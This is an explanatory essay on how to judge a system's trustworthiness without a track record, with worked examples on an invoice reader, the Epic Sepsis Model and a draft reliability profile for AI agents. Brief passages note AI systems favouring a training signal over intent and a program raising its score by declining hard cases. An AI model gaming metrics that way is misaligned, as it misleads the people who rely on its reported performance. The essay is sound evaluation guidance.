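# Judging whether a system can be trusted before it has a track record

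## The problem: a decision to make and no record to consult

People often have to decide whether to rely on a machine before anyone has seen it do the work they want from it. A hospital may be the first to buy a new diagnostic program, or a regulator may have to rule on a vehicle that has driven only on test routes. People usually judge a system by its *track record*, the recorded results of that version of the system doing the same work in the same setting. Without one, the *evaluator* (the person or body deciding whether to rely on or approve the system) works mainly from what a *guarantor* supplies. The guarantor is whoever vouches for the system, whether its designer, developer, seller or certifier, and can provide performance figures, a description of the data behind them, and an account of what the designer meant the system to do.

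In a hypothetical case, a company is considering a new system that reads supplier invoices and enters the amount due into its accounts. The seller reports 88% accuracy on 500 test invoices (440 right, 60 wrong), of which 80% were printed and 20% handwritten. The buyer's own invoices are 40% printed and 60% handwritten. The *evaluation distribution* is the mix of cases on which a guarantor, here the seller, measured performance. The *deployment distribution* is the mix the system will handle in the evaluator's setting, here the buyer's. The two differ in this case, and nobody has yet run the system on the buyer's invoices.

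### Trust, trustworthiness, competence and reliability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the psychology of working with automated systems, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and a person can have one without the other. An operator may trust a device but have no time to switch it on, or may use a device they distrust because a manager insists. A long list of customers is therefore weak evidence that those customers trust a product, and weaker evidence that the product deserves their trust.

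Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and people can trust a system more or less than it deserves. Lee and See give examples of both errors. People misuse a system when they trust it too much, as the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did when they left a failed navigation system unchecked for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them, leaving a useful system idle. An evaluator with no track record to consult can make either error.

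No evaluator sees trustworthiness directly. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, and propose that people infer the first from cues, such as a reported accuracy, a manual, a certification label, a company logo or the look of the screen. The judgment is accurate only if the cues are relevant and available, and the person notices them and weighs them properly. The quality of the training data, for example, is relevant, but a seller may not disclose it. An attractive screen is available to everyone but may be unrelated to accuracy. The model is a theoretical proposal, but it draws on experiments, some of which suggest that lay people give more weight to a few encounters of their own than to large-scale testing. A buyer who watches a seller's demonstration on ten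 invoices may therefore give it too much weight.

Schlicker and colleagues also treat trustworthiness as relative to the judge's standards. In their example, a novice might accept a diagnostic aid that is right 85% of the time, while an expert who does better unaided might demand 95%. Likewise, whether 88% is good enough for the invoice buyer depends on how often its clerks mistype an amount.

*Competence* is a system's ability to do its task well enough, and *reliability* is how consistently it does the task under the conditions of use. An invoice reader that copes with handwriting on clean scans but makes mistakes on creased photocopies is competent but not reliable. An overall success rate can hide such differences. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, four skills all succeeded in 96–97% of runs, but the share of runs that ended in an abort, such as a dropped object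 or a move outside the workspace, was close to zero for some, about 1% for others and 3–4% at worst.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust in automation into three kinds. Performance is what the system does now and has done in the past, including its competence and reliability. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designer built the system and whether its present use falls within the *design intent*, which is what the designer meant it to do, for whom and within what limits.

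Without a performance history, people can still judge a system by its process and purpose. They may also have some evidence of performance. The seller of the invoice reader has its 500 test results, but these come from other people's invoices, and the seller wants to make the sale.

According to Lee and See, people fill such gaps by inferring the likely process from the designer's intent and estimating performance from their understanding of the process. An evaluator with no record has to rely mainly on these inferences, and either can be wrong. A designer may intend a program to read handwriting but choose a method that does it poorly, and even a sound method may fail on some invoices. The headings are still useful for checking one kind of evidence against another. If a seller says the program's purpose is to read any supplier's invoice but tests it mostly on printed ones, the buyer has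 a reason to ask why.

In the research that Lee and See review, trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile, and trust with several bases holds up better. This finding is about people's attitudes, and a stable attitude can still be mistaken. Lee and See also describe trust that involves no personal history, as when people trust an engineer they have never met because of the profession's education and regulation. Whether that trust is justified depends on how well the schools and regulators do their work.

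### When trust is warranted

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) examine when trust is justified. On their account, a person always trusts a system to do something in particular, and they call any such expected behaviour a contract. They argue that any discussion of trust in AI has to make the contract explicit. A contract also has a context. A medical classifier, for example, may fulfil its contract on samples like those in its training data but break it on samples whose features were rare there. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of fulfilling it.

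Trust is *warranted* when that capability causes it. Jacovi and colleagues imagine testing this by measuring how far people trust the system, making the system worse or better, and measuring again. Trust is warranted to the extent that it changes with the capability. If it doesn't change, something else was causing it. In their example, a well-funded developer may produce both a polished interface and a good model, so the two often go together, but a user who trusts the model because of the interface would still trust it after someone had ruined its predictions.

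Trust can therefore be unwarranted even when a system works well. The buyer who chose the invoice reader for its screens may be lucky and never regret it.

Evaluators can rarely tamper with a seller's product, so they usually can't run the full experiment. They can still ask whether each piece of evidence would look different if the system were worse. A logo would look the same, but a test result would differ, provided that the seller tested the version for sale and reported the result honestly.

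On this account, trust can be warranted even without a track record. Jacovi and colleagues compare the AI system to a doctor, whom patients may trust because of a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from an institution that examines its students rigorously. In both cases, the patient is trusting a way of evaluating the doctor. A patient may also trust a doctor whose reasoning they can see and which matches what they expect of good reasoning, for instance because the doctor cites respectable studies. Both the degree and the reasoning are available on the doctor's first day. For software, a test set can serve the same purpose as the degree, but only if it resembles the cases the system will face.

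Jacovi and colleagues apply their definition of trust only to systems that users see as having something like intentions, and an invoice reader may not be one. The idea of an explicit contract does not depend on that restriction.

### How a record comes to be missing

A system may be so new that nobody has used it anywhere. The evaluator then has only the guarantor's evidence and what is known about similar products. The invoice reader is one such system.

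A new version of an established system has no track record of its own, only its predecessor's. That record is still of some use, but how much depends on what changed. The developer may have changed a part that has no effect on the task, or replaced the component that made the old version good at it. Release notes written to advertise improvements are a poor guide to what became worse.

The third case is a known version of a system in a new setting. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that might be 95% accurate on light skin and 80% on dark skin. Two clinics that use the same software and hold it to the same standards would then get different value from it if their patients differ in skin tone. The setting can also change while the system stays in place. In another of their examples, a program that detects a virus becomes less accurate as the virus mutates,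 though nobody has changed the program. A track record can therefore stop applying without anyone noticing, and an evaluator who asks only whether the product is established will miss the change.

### Why waiting for a record may not help

The buyer could let others go first, or run a trial, and decide when the results are in. This works well when errors are frequent. If the seller's figure held for the buyer, 100 invoices would produce about 12 wrong amounts, and a short trial with a clerk checking every entry would give the buyer a rough idea of the true error rate.

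Rare errors are harder to rule out. Suppose the system occasionally misreads a decimal point and enters a hundred times the amount due, and the buyer could tolerate this on no more than 1 invoice in 1,000. How many invoices in a row would the system have to process without this error to show that it is good enough?

Let each invoice carry the same probability *p* of this fault, independently of the others. The chance of *n* invoices in a row without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%, so that any higher failure rate would produce so clean a run less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

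*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets out for small medical trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged this "rule of three" on surgeons who were reporting operations without complications, and gave it for *n* above 30.

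So 100 clean trials support a bound of about 3%, and 300 support a bound of about 1%. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. Even a flawless system would need that many, because the evaluator couldn't otherwise show that its failure rate is that low. If one trial fails, the same method requires about 4,700. At 250 invoices a month, 3,000 trials would take a year, with a clerk checking each amount, and the seller might well release a new version in the meantime.

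Shorter tests let bad systems through. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* tested each robot skill 100 times and rejected any that aborted even once. A skill that aborts in 1% of runs passes this test 37% of the time, and one that aborts in 2% passes 13% of the time. One of the skills that passed later aborted in reuse, but this was well within the bound the test had set.

For the gravest failures, the record needed is impractically long. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. To show with 95% confidence a rate no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure from the study, and 3/*n* gives the same result. Kalra and Paddock concluded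 that existing fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive such distances. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, complained that the report ignores two aerospace papers that made the point almost a quarter of a century earlier. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman called the report dated because later work has found further threats to any conclusion that the vehicles are safe. Because of those threats, even the full mileage would leave doubts.

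Choosing more informative trials partly solves this problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analyses tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output from AI models. A clean result on 520 prompts is weak evidence about whether a model's rate of harmful output is 1 in 1,000 or half that, because the result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. If a procedure instead provokes a failure 90% of the time in a bad system and 10% of the time in an acceptable one, a single clean result provides as much evidence as clean results on roughly 4,400 of those ordinary prompts. Kaur chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them. Similarly, the invoice buyer may learn more from a few dozen invoices with awkward decimal points than from several hundred unselected ones, if bad systems make mistakes on the awkward invoices and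 good systems do not.

Not everyone can wait for a track record, because results from real use accumulate only if somebody relies on the system first. That person has to decide without those results.

### What stands in for the record

When a system has no track record, the evaluator has to start from what they expect of it and how uncertain they are. Statisticians call this a *prior*. Formally, it is a probability distribution for the system's performance, such as a list of possible failure rates with a degree of belief beside each.

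Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show why prior knowledge matters most when the record is short. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first 167 patients given a new agent have no reaction, but an observed rate of zero does not mean the true rate is zero. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate, without using what radiologists know about such products. Winkler and colleagues suggest a prior centred on the old agent's rate of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.75%. They calculate that this prior counts for about as much as observing 28 patients. Combining it with the 167 clean results lowers the upper limit from 1.8% to 0.11%.

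Most of that reduction comes from the prior, so the result depends on the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one. Avoiding assumptions is hard, because even priors that statisticians regard as neutral can give different results. Winkler and colleagues tried several of them on the same 167 patients, and the upper limits ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. The invoice buyer has no long-used predecessor with a known error rate, so it has to form its prior from the seller's 500 test invoices, the system's purpose and design, and the results of comparable products elsewhere.

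## Turning the stated purpose into a claim that can be tested

The buyer has no results of its own, but it knows what the invoice reader is for. A stated purpose is evidence about a system's behaviour because designers usually achieve at least part of what they intend. A vague purpose is weak evidence, so the evaluator's first job is to turn it into a claim that a test could disprove.

### Predicting a machine from its purpose

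In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described people as taking the *design stance* when they predict what a machine will do from what each part is for, ignoring what the parts are made of. Anyone can predict this way that a typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin. A radio engineer does the same with a wiring diagram by assuming that every resistor and transistor performs its task. These predictions come true only if the machine works as designed. Predicting a breakdown requires the *physical stance*, which starts from the object's actual state and the laws of nature.

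A buyer usually knows less than the radio engineer, because sellers state a system's purpose but don't share its diagram. In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) point out that Dennett's examples mix two ways of reasoning. In the first, a person assumes only that an object has parts with functions. In the second, which they call the intentional designer stance, the person also assumes that a rational designer with goals and beliefs gave the parts those functions.

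A buyer who reasons from a seller's stated purpose has to make those stronger assumptions, so the prediction can fail in more ways. The designer may have wrongly believed that few suppliers write invoices by hand. The method may not have achieved the goal, or the machine may break. The prediction also loses its basis when the user has a different purpose from the designer. Vermaas and colleagues recall two of Dennett's cases, an old iron bought as a doorstop and a mainframe computer used as a boat's anchor. The new owners can infer almost nothing from the makers' intentions about how well either will work.

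### Obligations that come from a function

A system's purpose can also supply the standard for judging it. Simion and Kelp (2023) propose in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that an AI system is trustworthy if its disposition to meet the obligations that come from its function is strong enough for the context. Something can have obligations in this sense without having a mind. For example, a heart ought to pump blood, and it is malfunctioning if it doesn't.

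An artefact gets its *design function* from its designer's intentions, and it may never fulfil that function. Simion and Kelp mention the Museum of Failed Inventions, which collects artefacts that never did. An artefact can also have an *etiological function*, which comes from a history of success. Knives have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut, this benefited people, and the benefit helps explain why knives still exist.

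The distinction matters when the design is bad. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detecting program whose design prevents it from recognising even the simplest tumours. The program does everything its designer planned, yet it is less trustworthy than an ordinary one. They explain that such programs continue to exist because they recognise tumours, and that the standard this sets overrides the designer's plan. By the same reasoning, the seller of an invoice reader can't excuse wrong totals by pointing to a modest specification. A system of an entirely new kind has no such history, so its designer's intentions are the only source of a standard.

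A system can perform a harmful function well. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, gives the example of YouTube's recommender, which the company optimised to keep people watching. Carter cites research as evidence that it contributed to the disproportionate recommendation of conspiracy videos. If every function creates obligations, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as people keep watching, which Carter considers plainly wrong. Simion and Kelp could instead count only functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as identifying tumours or faces. They would then have to deny that AlphaCode, which writes code, can be trustworthy, and Carter sees no good reason to class it with the recommender.

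In their reply in *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) accept that every function counts. On their view, the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching. Preventing conspiracy theories is not one of its functions, so nobody can call it trustworthy in that respect. A gang member who promptly carries out a killing the boss ordered is likewise a trustworthy gang member, however abhorrent the act. Moral norms, they argue, govern whether and how people should use the system but do not affect how trustworthy it is.

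The reply is consistent, but it makes the word "trustworthy" less useful to the person who has to rely on the system. A viewer who wants accurate videos gains nothing from the recommender's success at its own task. An evaluator therefore has to ask whose purpose a function serves. If the seller built the invoice reader to process as many invoices as possible without a clerk's help, it could fulfil that function by guessing at amounts it could not read. The buyer should base the claim on what it needs from the system, and use the seller's purpose as evidence of whether the system will meet that need.

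### What training does to the designer's intent

Reasoning from purpose faces a serious objection when the system learned its task. The developer of such a system chooses a *training signal*, such as a score, and the training process adjusts the system until it scores well, whereas the author of a conventional program writes the steps directly. The trained system's behaviour therefore depends on what the signal rewarded, which may differ from what the developer intended.

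Carter gives examples but does not measure the effect. He says the ChatGPT of early 2023 was optimised for conversational fluency and so favoured it over accuracy when the two conflicted, even though people used it to look up facts. For a cancer detector, the signal is accuracy in identifying tumours from images, which is very close to the purpose. The size of the gap between signal and purpose therefore depends on the signal. If the invoice seller trained its program to read as many characters as possible correctly, a lost decimal point would count as no worse an error than a misspelt street name, though the buyer would pay a hundred times the amount due.

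Dennett had already noticed a limit of the design stance in 1971, though for a different reason. The best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from their design. An opponent could only look for the best move and assume the computer would find it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and he calls its predictions precarious because they assume the design is optimal. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum essay, argues that the stance is still the best available tool for explaining how large language models behave. The stance is much less useful for deciding whether to rely on a system, because it assumes the competence in question.

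A developer's intent cannot establish how well a system performs, but it is some evidence of what the developer tested, because developers tend to collect and test the cases they have in mind. A seller that set out to read printed invoices will probably have tested mostly printed ones, and this seller's test set was 80% printed.

A program's purpose also suggests which errors its developers tried to avoid. If they built it to make old invoices searchable, they will care about suppliers' names and may tolerate a wrong total. If it feeds the accounts, they should care most about the total. The purpose can also suggest which uses nobody considered. A seller that speaks only of invoices may never have tried a credit note, which records money the supplier owes the buyer, and the program might enter it as money the buyer owes. These are guesses about what the developers did. The buyer can ask the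 seller about each one, and the development methods provide further evidence.

### When the purpose is too broad

Such guesses are much harder to make about a general-purpose language model. If its developer says it helps people with a wide range of tasks, almost any behaviour fits that description, so we can predict very little from it.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, discuss this problem in banks and payment companies, where staff use shared platforms to build AI agents (systems that take actions, such as changing a file or sending a payment). The payments company Stripe connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. They write that one reliability claim for a whole platform would be "too broad to bind anything". They propose that the platform's claim should state only what no agent on it can do, such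 as reach data outside its authorised context. A single counterexample would refute that claim. The platform's claim would not cover how well any agent does its work, so each agent also needs its own claim, tied to a particular model version, set of tools and set of permissions.

Suppose that the invoice reader is a general-purpose model to which the seller has added a page of instructions. The stated purpose then comes from the seller, who configured the agent but didn't train the model. The company that trained it may never have tested it on an invoice. The stated purpose is therefore weaker evidence than the same words from a company that had trained a model for the task.

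### The parts of a claim

A *claim* states what the system does, for which inputs, how well and under what conditions, precisely enough that someone could show it to be false. It makes explicit what Jacovi and colleagues call the contract. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) insist that specification must come before verification. They define reliability over a specified period and under specified conditions, so an evaluator who leaves out either has nothing definite to check.

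The evaluator first describes the task as an observable result, then lists the kinds of input, roughly how common each is, and the conditions the claim depends on. Bergstra and Burgess (2006), in *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*, argue that a conditional promise is not truly a promise unless the promiser also promises that the condition will hold. A seller that promises accuracy on clean scans has promised little to a buyer whose suppliers send creased photocopies. The evaluator should therefore record who will ensure that each condition holds.

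Bergstra and Burgess also treat contradictory promises as a reason to be less confident. If a seller's brochure promises that the system can read any supplier's invoice, but the contract excludes handwriting, the buyer should settle which promise applies before testing anything.

The metric is the rule for counting successes, including who decides what the right answer was. The threshold is the lowest acceptable score. The evaluator should set it before seeing results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons to accept a disappointing score. Serious failures need a separate limit because a good average can hide them. The exclusions are the inputs and uses that the guarantor does not vouch for. The evaluator also lists the changes that would void the claim, such as a new version of the system.

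All this is harder to write in advance for a system that keeps learning in use. Chance and colleagues note that conventional engineering assumes complete and fixed requirements, an assumption that fits such a system very badly. They recommend continuing to monitor the system in operation. An evaluator can also put a short time limit on the claim.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues offer a standard form for such claims, the Agent Reliability Profile. It is a working draft of September 2026, and the group behind it includes a former head of a US bank regulator and staff of the non-profit MLCommons. Each Profile describes one agent, as set up by one institution, on four axes. The table shows the axes with one of the draft's worked examples, an agent that examines alerts about possible financial crime and recommends what to do.

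| Axis | The example agent | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier, from T0 (only reads or suggests) to T4 (acts without approval at the time) | T2: an analyst approves before the bank settles any case | Approval logs show that analysts accept by reflex |
| Operational design domain, the setting for which the institution intends the agent | Retail alerts about two patterns of suspicious transactions | The agent carries on after leaving this domain |
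| Action classes, permitted and prohibited | May read, analyse, draft and recommend; may not close a case or contact a customer | The agent's access rights allow a class outside the permitted set |
| Control envelope, the safeguards around the agent | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, a full record of each run | A safeguard appears in the documents but is missing from the running system |

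A Profile also has *floors*, which are pass-or-fail conditions for the agent. A failed safety floor blocks the Profile even when average performance is high. One floor for the example agent is that it must not invent facts in the reports it drafts. An invalidation list gives the changes that void the Profile or require new tests, such as a different model, a more consequential type of action or the removal of an important safeguard. The example claim is valid for at most a month.

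The evidence in a Profile can vary in strength. At Level 1, the institution compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings without running any tests. Level 2 requires the institution to test the agent in its own environment, and Level 3 requires a qualified independent assessor to run the tests. Each of the four axes has its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of these, so thorough tests of one axis cannot raise it while another is untested. A separate flag marks results from a shared benchmark, which allow comparison between institutions but add no assurance about the agent in production.

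An institution can reach Level 1, and much of Level 2, before the agent does any real work. The autonomy axis is an exception. It requires some track record, because the approval logs from the actual deployment show whether analysts really check what they approve. Hsu and colleagues regard those logs as indispensable even at the highest level. An institution can get an early indication by adding harmless errors to the agent's proposals and counting how many the analysts catch.

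The draft is still untried. The first step in its programme is to find out whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words, and the draft acknowledges that institutions and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. The two worked examples are also incomplete as claims, because they require an agent to recognise the limits of its domain "above the mandatory threshold" without giving a number, and they don't state how often the agent's work has to be right. A buyer who uses the form has to supply both figures.

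### The invoice reader

The seller promises in its brochure that the product "automates invoice entry". No result could refute this, because a program that got nine out of ten amounts wrong would still be automating entry. The buyer might replace it with the following claim and ask the seller to sign it.

| Part | The claim |
|---|---|
| Task | The system reads the amount due on each supplier invoice and enters it into the accounts |
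| Inputs | The buyer's own invoices, 40% printed and 60% handwritten |
| Conditions | The buyer scans every invoice on its office scanner at an agreed resolution |
| Metric | The share of all invoices on which the entry matches, to the penny, the amount that two clerks agree on; an invoice that the system declines to read counts as wrong |
| Threshold | At least 88% |
| Serious failure | An entry a hundred times too large: none on 50 invoices chosen for awkward decimal points, and no more than 1 in 1,000 in use |
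| Exclusions | Credit notes and invoices in foreign currencies |
| Changes that void the claim | A new version of the system, a new scanner, or a shift of more than ten percentage points in the share of handwritten invoices; otherwise the claim lapses after six months |

Counting a declined invoice as wrong treats it as seriously as a wrong amount, even though a clerk can quickly type in an amount the system has declined to read, while a wrong amount may go unnoticed. But without this rule, the seller could raise the system's score by having it decline every difficult invoice. The buyer can check the 50 chosen invoices in an afternoon but has no quick way to confirm the limit of 1 in 1,000, although that limit could prove false in use.

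The buyer also needs to decide what result would count against the 88%. It could draw 100 invoices at random from recent months and reject the claim if the system gets 19 or more wrong. A system that is right 88% of the time would fail this test less than 3% of the time. A system that is right 75% of the time would fail about 94% of the time, but one that is right 80% of the time would still pass more than a third of the time. A buyer who cares about the difference between 80% and 88% needs a larger sample.

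The seller may refuse to sign. Its 88% came from a test set with only 20% handwriting, and it might offer the figure only for that mix. The buyer would then know, before running any invoices, that nobody vouches for the figure on invoices like the buyer's.

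## Reading the guarantor's performance figures

The seller's 88% depends on what counted as a correct entry, who supplied the right answers, which invoices were included and which version of the program was reported. The figure alone does not reveal these choices, and even an honest figure can mislead a buyer who would have chosen differently, so an evaluator has to ask about each one. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had tested it adequately, and the later dispute over its accuracy was about choices of this kind.

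### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model to warn staff which patients may develop sepsis. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital.

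Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and obtained an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis.

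Epic disputed the result, telling MedCity News (2021) that the researchers had not allowed for the fine-tuning a hospital must do before using the model, and pointing to a Colorado health system where the model had outperformed the existing warning score. Both sides also cited the same 183 patients with sepsis, whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. Wong, Otles and colleagues described them as only 7% of the sepsis cases, while an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that staff might otherwise have missed them.

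Later studies of the same version also reported lower performance than Epic had. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction models for the hospital group Northwell Health. Three of the studies covered the sepsis model, with results from 11 sites and a pooled AUC of 0.65. Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the review mostly covered its first-generation models.

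Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version, released in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems and 227,091 patient encounters. Independent tests therefore roughly reproduced this figure, but not Epic's earlier one. An evaluator who had seen only Epic's two figures could not have told which one independent tests would support.

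### What counted as correct, and who decided

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to two decisions by Epic. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics.

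Billing codes are a poor guide to who has sepsis. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, a study of hospital records, found the correct code in only 30.7% of cases of severe sepsis. If nobody had written "sepsis" in the patient's chart, the chance of such a code was 5.5%. When a model is tested against these codes, a correct warning can be counted as a false alarm. One critic quoted in MedCity News argued that the model had in effect learned to predict which patients a hospital would bill for sepsis.

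The Michigan team relied mainly on clinical criteria, such as signs of organ dysfunction. Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", because the two sides were measuring different things, but he objected that Epic's definition is not the one that matters to patients or hospitals.

The choice of definition alone can change the result. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 encounters in one group of hospitals and scored it against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 with the definition behind US hospital quality reports, 0.89 with the one most common in research, and 0.85 with one designed for public health surveillance.

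Timing can matter even more, because an alert is of little use once a doctor has recognised sepsis, and by then the patient's record contains strong hints. The first version of the model even used antibiotic orders as an input. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how far the model depended on such hints. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, the model's AUC was 87% over the whole hospital stay, 62% before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53%, barely better than chance, before anyone ordered a blood culture. The first drop, 25 points, is larger than the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's.

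Even a careful definition of onset may place it too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7 hours before the onset given by Sepsis-3, the common research definition. A model that warns three hours before Sepsis-3 onset would therefore warn about four hours after those clinicians wanted to act.

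The evaluator also needs to know what counts as one case. The sepsis model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, so a tester can score each patient once or score each prediction separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports both for the model's second version on 31,951 hospitalisations. Scoring per patient gave an AUC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every true one, while scoring per prediction gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

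Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual per-patient method overstates the model's performance. For patients who develop sepsis, the method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alerts. The other patients mostly have short stays, which leave less time for false alerts. Scoring each prediction also has a problem, because the result depends on how far ahead the tester looks for sepsis. A hospital that wants a list of patients to watch might prefer the per-patient method, but one that expects a nurse to answer every alert needs each prediction scored.

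The seller of an invoice-reading program can choose which accuracy figure to advertise. Suppose the program reads each character correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent. It will get a six-character amount entirely right only 0.98⁶, or about 89%, of the time. Both figures are true, but the second is more useful to the buyer, who pays whole amounts. The buyer should also ask who typed the correct amounts for the test. If the seller's staff produced them by correcting the program's own output, they may have missed some of its mistakes.

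### The threshold and the rarity of the condition

An AUC summarises how well a model ranks patients across every possible threshold, but a hospital has to use a single threshold. At a given threshold, *sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, and *specificity* is the share of patients without sepsis who don't. At the Michigan threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33% and specificity was 83%.

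A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms. Epic's spokesperson complained that the researchers had chosen a threshold that "casts a wide net". A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases at a threshold of 6 and would have missed at least as many at any higher one.

A good AUC doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested another Epic model, which estimates the risk of harm from opioids, in three health systems. Its AUC was 0.815, which they call excellent, yet its sensitivity was very low.

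Staff who receive an alert want to know something else, namely how likely it is that this patient has sepsis. This is the *positive predictive value*, and it depends on *prevalence*, which is how common the condition is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies the Michigan sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 hospitalisations at two levels of prevalence.

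| | Sepsis in 7% | Sepsis in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| True alerts (33% of them) | 23 | 7 |
| Patients without sepsis | 930 | 980 |
| False alerts (17% of them) | 158 | 167 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 13% | 4% |

The model detects sepsis equally well in both columns. Its alerts are less often right in the second because fewer patients have sepsis and slightly more patients without it can trigger false alerts. In the actual Michigan data, 843 of 6,971 alerts (12%) were right, because the prevalence of sepsis there was 6.6%.

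A guarantor can make the predictive value look much better by testing on a set with an unusually high proportion of positive cases. If half the patients in the test had sepsis, 66% of the same model's alerts would be correct. An evaluator should therefore ask for the sensitivity and specificity and use them to calculate the predictive value at the prevalence in their own setting. The result is still approximate because sensitivity and specificity can also vary between groups of patients.

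Overall accuracy is a worse guide when the condition is rare. A program that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% of the Michigan hospitalisations correctly, compared with about 80% for the Epic model.

For the invoice buyer, the rare event is an entry a hundred times too large. Suppose the seller adds a feature that flags 90% of these errors and 5% of correct entries. If the error occurs on 1 invoice in 1,000, a clerk will have to check more than 50 flagged invoices for each real error found. The buyer would not have guessed this workload from the 90% figure. The checking may still be worthwhile, since one such payment could cost far more than the clerk's time.

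The second version of the sepsis model also produces many false alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold separately at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's could have had a very different rate of alerts.

### How many cases, and how much uncertainty

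Any score from a sample is uncertain. With 440 correct entries out of 500, a 95% confidence interval for the seller's accuracy runs from about 85% to 91%. A program with a true accuracy anywhere in that range could plausibly have produced the seller's result.

The uncertainty is larger for any subgroup. Only 100 of the seller's 500 invoices were handwritten, and a score on 100 invoices has a margin of error of six to ten points if the true accuracy is between 50% and 88%. Most of the buyer's invoices are handwritten, so the buyer should ask for that score separately and expect it to be imprecise.

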